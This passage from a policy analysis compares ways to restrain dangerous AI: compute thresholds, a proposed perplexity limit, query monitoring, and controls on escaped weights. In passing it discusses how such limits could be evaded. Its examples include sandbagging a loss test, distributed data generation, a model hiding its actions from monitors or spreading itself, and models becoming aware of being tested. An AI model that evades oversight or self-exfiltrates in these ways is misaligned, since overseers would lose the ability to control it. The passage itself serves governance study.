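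It also weakens the physical test in MIRI's draft, which relies on large training runs needing fast connections between chips. The chips that generate the data send only text to the cluster that adjusts the weights, so they don't need fast connections and can be in several places. In this example the text would be about a terabyte, which an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in a little over two hours. The cluster would need about 77 H100s for a month, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters that small to be quite difficult to find.

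Chips that answer customers' questions and chips that produce training data may be running the same program, so even a perfect classifier of the work on each chip wouldn't reliably distinguish them. Inspectors would have to check what data a training cluster receives and ask where it came from.

### The case for keeping thresholds

Ruiloba Portilla argues that thresholds like MIRI's remain useful even though models can use more computation at deployment. On four tests covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and long documents, extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every half-year period with enough data. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens. The best results therefore required both heavy training and heavy inference.

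A comparison of two OpenAI models released on the same day supports this. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, was trained with nine times more computation than gpt-oss-20b and scored higher on every test. It also gained about five times more from each additional token on a test of scientific programming. The smaller model gained more on a test of agents handling customer service, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it.

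The evidence has some weaknesses. Most companies don't disclose their training computation, so Ruiloba Portilla had to estimate it. The tests mostly have answers that are easy to verify. The analysis doesn't cover cases where a model makes repeated attempts and a program selects the best one, which may be where inference scaling is most powerful. Models with more training also tend to be newer, so some of their advantage may come from better methods.

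Ord also thinks regulators should keep thresholds, because models above them benefit from extra inference too and will probably still include the most capable systems. This is a good argument if the law has what Toner calls a frontier target. But MIRI's target is a fixed level of capability, so even if larger models are better, permitted models must stay below the dangerous level with any amount of inference. The diminishing returns are encouraging, though the rise in useful token budgets is a reason for concern.

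Ruiloba Portilla worries more about iterated distillation, because it produces a better model of similar size and the process can then repeat from that higher level. A threshold could still limit it if regulators counted all the inference involved and added up successive rounds.

### Repairs to the thresholds

One possible fix is a rule that covers both training and inference. Ord suggests including every model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, plus models above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, that developers have trained further to use heavy inference. This would include many reasoning models that existing thresholds miss. It would also complicate the rule, and as developers came to train nearly all their models to reason, the lower figure would in effect become the threshold.

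A regulator could instead calculate an equivalent amount of training with the formula above. But *m* depends on how much inference the person running the model chooses to use, so a regulator would have to assume the largest amount that a dangerous user could afford. The result would also depend heavily on *k*, which differs between tasks.

Testing what models can do removes the need to convert one kind of computation into another. *The Inference Gap* notes that a test with a fixed inference budget goes out of date when users can afford a larger one, and recommends tests that take the budget into account. The European code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to consider inference. According to Ord, European officials can also place a model in the strictest category based on its capabilities, while California's SB 53 doesn't allow this.

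Such tests need a lot of computation, especially for tasks that take days. Testers can use less by testing with several amounts of computation and checking whether the score is still rising at the largest. If it is, they haven't found the model's limit and shouldn't report the last score as the limit. If the score has leveled off, the result is more reassuring, but it holds only for the methods they tried. Like other capability tests, these take place after the model exists, so they can't replace a rule that a regulator applies before training.

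Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes limiting the speed of computation as well as the amount. An international agreement would put a hard cap on the computation used to train a model and limit the rate at which an AI system could perform inference. Chips could help enforce these limits by connecting only to approved chips, or by stopping after a licensed amount of computation until an authority renewed the license. Aguirre believes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls. Ansari found that no secure meter has a working prototype, which suggests that a tamper-resistant version will take longer.

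A rate limit addresses the danger of an AI system that works too fast for people to supervise. It does less to stop someone who needs only a few answers and can wait for them. The sixteen H100s in the earlier example are slow by the standards of a leading company, yet they could produce 1,000 heavily amplified answers a day. Aguirre also acknowledges that as chips get faster, the rules would apply to ever smaller clusters and eventually perhaps to single chips, and that better algorithms could require lower caps or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

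### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting a result of training instead of the computation that goes into it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values mean better prediction. Developers measure both on text the model didn't see in training, after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

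*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that better prediction is behind most advances in AI and that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on the company's own test, but doesn't know what they will be. Testing for misalignment is likely to get harder at the same time because models will be more aware of being tested. Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

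Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

One advantage of a perplexity limit over a FLOP threshold is that regulators don't have to keep lowering it as better algorithms let developers reach the same loss with less computation. Loss also falls fairly predictably during pre-training, so a developer could stop before crossing the limit.

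OpenAI's figures suggest that pre-training has recently improved quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Ord's 2025 analysis of inference at deployment assumed that pre-training would advance only slowly, which now seems to fit the preceding years but not 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the acceleration is partly an artifact of OpenAI's test, which used a small amount of text from the company's own code.

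### Kaplan's reply and the problem of comparison

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

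OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's reply, gives the losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as between 0.902 and 0.904. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have allowed o3 and forbidden the less capable GPT-4.5.

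Kaplan warns that a limit would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made o3 more sensitive to its grader. According to Lorica, Anthropic fears that companies would use the delay to find better training methods. That could make progress very rapid once the limit was lifted.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the leading closed models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit would at most slow progress to roughly half its current speed, with a range of 35% to 75%. Progress could well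 be faster than this estimate, because companies under a limit would put more effort into post-training and inference.

Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing models from one company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the second's loss per token will be about 23% lower. Measuring loss per character would correct for this, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment.

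Deliberate evasion is harder to correct for, as an extreme example from Ivanov shows. A model that never used the letter Z would assign zero probability to any text containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary writing would be infinite, however capable it was. A company might more subtly make a model predict the test text badly, then restore the ability during post-training.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which companies would not train models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They conclude that this would be good, though less so than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a larger set of limits. Checking compliance would take more than the chip counts and cable inspections in MIRI's draft. An inspector would need access to the model before post-training,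 a suitable test text that the company had not seen, and some way to tell whether later training had restored abilities that the company had hidden.

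## Which controls follow from which source of danger

Barnett and colleagues treat the powers to restrict training, post-training and inference separately. These powers require partly different measures. It makes sense to count post-training separately because people can fine-tune a model long after someone else has pre-trained it.

Their 2025 paper lists 35 measures that could help provide these powers. A training-compute threshold restricts training, as would chips that can run models but can't train them efficiently. Models that resist fine-tuning would restrict post-training, even by people who have the weights. Letting only selected users query a model restricts inference. Tracking chips and inspecting data centers can support all three powers.

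Barnett and colleagues consider 15 of the measures technologically ready, including tracking chip shipments and limiting the release of open models. They think 12 need significant effort and 8 have no working prototype. The last group includes several measures that would still help after weights escaped, such as models that run only on particular hardware and the monitoring of home computers. They call their ideas "relatively nascent", so the list is more useful for sorting measures than for judging whether they would work.

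Once someone has trained a dangerous model, controls have to target inference. The choice of controls therefore depends on whether such a model already exists, as well as on where the harm would happen.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The expected harm from a future model with no controls can be divided into four shares that add up to 1: harm during training (*T*), harm during the developer's internal use (*I*), harm by outside users whose queries the developer handles (*U*), and harm from stolen or published weights (*W*). All the numbers here are invented.

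Control of training removes a fraction *a* of every share, because a model that nobody trains does no harm at any stage. It doesn't remove everything, since some developers would evade the limit and some dangerous models would fall below it. Query monitoring removes a fraction *b* of *U* and nothing else. The fraction of harm that remains is

under control of training: 1 − *a*

under query monitoring: 1 − *b* × *U*

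Query monitoring does better when *b* × *U* is greater than *a*. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.9, *U* has to be more than two thirds of all the harm.

| Main danger | *T* | *I* | *U* | *W* | Harm left by control of training | Harm left by query monitoring | Harm left by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | 5% | 5% | 80% | 10% | 40% | 28% | 11% |
| Misalignment before release | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 82% | 33% |
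| Escaped weights | 5% | 5% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 73% | 29% |

Query monitoring works better than control of training when customers do most of the harm, but it barely helps when most of the harm happens before there are any customers. If the weights escape, control of training does much better, even though only 10% of the harm in that case happens during training or internal use, because the developer can't monitor copies it doesn't run. Query monitoring is enough only if most of the harm would come through accounts the developer can monitor.

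### Combining and extending the controls

The last column assumes that query monitoring works equally well on models that get past the training limit, so the two fractions multiply. Adding query monitoring to training controls removes another 29 percentage points of harm when customers are the main danger, but only 7 when the main danger is misalignment before release.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also combines controls at several stages. To keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, it proposes tracking chips and stopping smuggling, protecting model weights from theft, and having AI companies detect and block malicious use. These measures would not stop a leading country from training a dangerous model itself. To prevent that, the paper relies on rival countries threatening to sabotage each other's projects. In *On restraining AI development for the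 sake of safety*, Carlsmith doubts that this would be stable, since a country might learn to defend itself against sabotage.

A government that wants both kinds of control doesn't need two entirely separate systems. Ansari finds that nine of the 20 controls on use, such as identity checks and usage records, have a close counterpart among controls on hardware. Another three depend on hardware controls. For example, keeping a model's use within one country requires knowing where the chips are. Ansari argues that one of the nine gives similar coverage at either stage only if most of the regulated activity happens at the stage where it is applied and developers can't easily substitute inference for training. Reasoning models already weaken the second condition, which is a reason to apply such controls at both stages.

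Monitoring can also cover what the developer's employees ask a model to do and what its agents do on internal systems. If monitoring worked as well there as it does outside the developer, the remaining harm would be 1 − *b* × (*I* + *U*). For misalignment before release, this would reduce the remaining harm from 82% to 55%. Also monitoring agents' actions during training would reduce it to 28%, which is less than would remain if training were controlled. The case for controlling training is therefore weaker if someone can reliably monitor the developer.

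But 0.9 is optimistic for a developer monitoring itself, especially if the model may be trying to hide what it does. If monitoring removed only half of the harm during training and internal use, 52% of the total harm would remain, and controlling training would again be the better option.

If the main danger is escaped weights, extending monitoring inside the developer helps much less, and better security helps more. If better security halved the harm from escaped weights, combining it with query monitoring would leave 43%, close to the 40% left by control of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that the most promising way to monitor all use of a model is to keep the weights in a few monitored places, with security that even the developer can't subvert.

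### When the dangerous model already exists

Control of training can reduce the harm from an existing model only by limiting its further training. If a fraction *e* of all expected harm comes from existing models, control of training removes only *a* × (1 − *e*) of the total. In the escaped-weights case, query monitoring removes more harm than control of training once *e* exceeds 55%, but at that point each still leaves 73% of the harm.

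Deleting the dangerous model would work only if other countries believed that its owner had deleted every copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers this an unsolved problem. A large training run puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves checkpoints along the way. Even if secure logs recorded all these copies, someone could try to extract the weights by measuring the chips' physical behavior, and the developer would be best placed to try. Barnett would therefore require, at a minimum, monitoring of the developer's inference and continued surveillance for stolen weights. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as weapons design, or check that the chips ran only approved models.

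It is also hard to say when a dangerous model exists. Barnett's definition includes any model that could substantially help to develop a catastrophic successor, or could be modified to do so. Barnett assumes in August 2026 that existing models do not meet this definition, and would let people keep using them. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research that month, under human supervision, which makes the assumption questionable. A government that adopted Barnett's definition might have to start monitoring inference years before any model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

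### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation uses the same value of *a* for every kind of harm, which favors training controls. Fraud and ordinary hacking don't require the largest models, so limiting large training runs would prevent less of that harm. If training controls removed only 20% of customer misuse, 72% of the harm in the customer-misuse case would remain, rather than 40%.

The comparison also favors query monitoring by assuming that blocked users won't switch to other models. A customer who loses an account can download an open-weight model that is a few months behind. In the customer-misuse case, query monitoring removes 72% of the harm. If more than a sixth of the removed harm returned through other models, controlling training would be the better choice.

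Detecting a dangerous user prevents harm only if someone responds effectively. OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account about eight months before the shooting, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), but the ban that followed did not prevent it. If monitoring detected 90% of the harm in time but the response prevented only half of that, *b* would be 0.45. Control of training, at 0.6, would then prevent more harm even if customers caused all of it. Monitoring users can also send the police to an innocent person's home after a false alarm, whereas a false alarm about a training run delays a company's project.

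Controls on training also delay the benefits of the models they forbid. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, offers a way to estimate whether a delay is worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the annual chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, a year's delay has to reduce the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points to benefit people alive today, or by more than 0.1 points to improve civilization's chances of survival.

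In the escaped-weights case, the delay that control of training can justify depends heavily on the size of the danger. Control of training removes an additional 33% of the total harm compared with query monitoring. If the harm is a 10% chance of extinction, that difference is 3.3 percentage points, which justifies a delay of about four years if only people alive today are counted. If the chance is 1%, it justifies about five months. If future generations are also counted, the justified delays are 33 years and about three years. These figures assume that query monitoring causes no delay and that a halt has no drawback except lost time.

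Each regime also concentrates power. Carlsmith notes that a national regulator can approve AI models without controlling them, as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any. A neutral regulator for rival countries would be harder to find, because its inspectors would have to see developers' secrets and might pass them to their own governments. Carlsmith worries that this would push countries toward one shared project, or toward a single dominant country that imposes the rules. Query monitoring gives power to AI companies, which can read their customers' requests and decide who gets the most capable models.

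Finally, a value of 0.6 for *a* is plausible only if rival countries cooperate, while a government can require query monitoring of any company that sells to its citizens. Carlsmith thinks cooperation may be more achievable than it looks. In one example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too, but if it expects restraint, racing would raise its own risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. This reasoning fails if either government thinks the danger isn't real.

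### The people each regime watches

MIRI's draft agreement would cover the owners of clusters larger than 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify such agreements, most ordinary processors, and graphics chips outside data centers, don't yet need monitoring. By contrast, OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

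| Regime | People it watches | What it examines | What would make it more intrusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of training | Owners of large clusters, chipmakers and AI researchers | Chips, code, training data and research | More efficient training, or training spread over many small sites |
| Query monitoring | Everyone who uses the service | Conversations and the actions of AI agents | Longer records and broader definitions of suspicious use |
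| Control of escaped weights | Anyone with enough hardware to run the model | Programs on small clusters, and perhaps on home computers | Smaller models that are equally capable |

The comparison also depends on how closely each person is observed and whether they know it. Software screens most users' conversations and no person reads them, while a researcher under MIRI's draft might have to attend regular interviews and account for each new job. But the researcher would know about the observation, while a user who asks a chatbot about an illness may not think about who else can read the question.

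Query monitoring would still be needed if training were controlled. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, some of which can already help with fraud or cyberattacks, so companies would presumably continue to screen requests. Most people would be monitored as much as they are now, and limits on training might prevent that monitoring from increasing.

### Whether waiting requires more invasive measures

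Barnett and colleagues claim that regulating dangerous AI after its deployment "will require much more invasive measures" and may not be possible at all. Barnett defends this claim at length in *The Closing Window*, though not in the 2025 paper. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A government that missed the chance to stop the training would have to watch every cluster capable of running the model.

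A rough calculation supports this. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold such a model with little room to spare, and a cluster of that size would be just small enough to avoid registration under MIRI's draft. Kimi K3 is larger, but at half a byte per weight it would fit on 18 H100s. To control copies of such models, a government would have to extend registration to much smaller clusters, which are also the hardest to find.

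Measures against a misaligned model that was spreading by itself could be much more extreme than inspecting a data center. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the machines it runs on and requiring customers of banks and cloud companies to prove they are human. As last resorts, they mention shutting down parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics with electromagnetic weapons, though they aren't sure that even these would work.

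The claim is much less convincing if a dangerous model's weights are still secure. Monitoring would then involve the developer and its customers, and nobody would have to search private computers. This monitoring would affect more people than inspecting training would, but companies already do much of it. The claim also matters less for misuse that a society can survive, since ordinary policing and better defenses can handle some of it after deployment.

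Controls on training also become more invasive the longer they last. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the fastest rate, it would take less than 14 months of progress before 16 H100s could match the capability of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in two weeks. At the slowest rate, it would take a little over four years. If developers also learned to train large models across many small sites, governments might ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between those sites.

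Restricting research could slow this, and Barnett thinks some restrictions would probably be necessary for any halt longer than a few months. But Carlsmith warns that being confident nobody is secretly improving algorithms would require "much scarier" surveillance than monitoring chips would. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Barnett, and guesses that a large coalition of governments could prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years mainly by controlling computation. If that is right, a halt of a few years could be less invasive than trying to contain escaped weights, though a halt of several decades might not be.

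Waiting may also do irreversible harm. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make AI harder to restrain and considers five of them almost impossible to undo, including the creation of a dangerous model and its release. Governments can in principle end an inspection program that proves unnecessary, though surveillance powers often outlast their original purpose. Carlsmith suggests expiry dates and several independent overseers to reduce that risk.

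Barnett's immediate recommendations are much less intrusive than a halt. Governments would track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. AI companies would report their models' capabilities and any incidents. None of this requires anyone to read users' conversations. These steps would also make a later halt easier to impose, so people who oppose a halt may resist them too.
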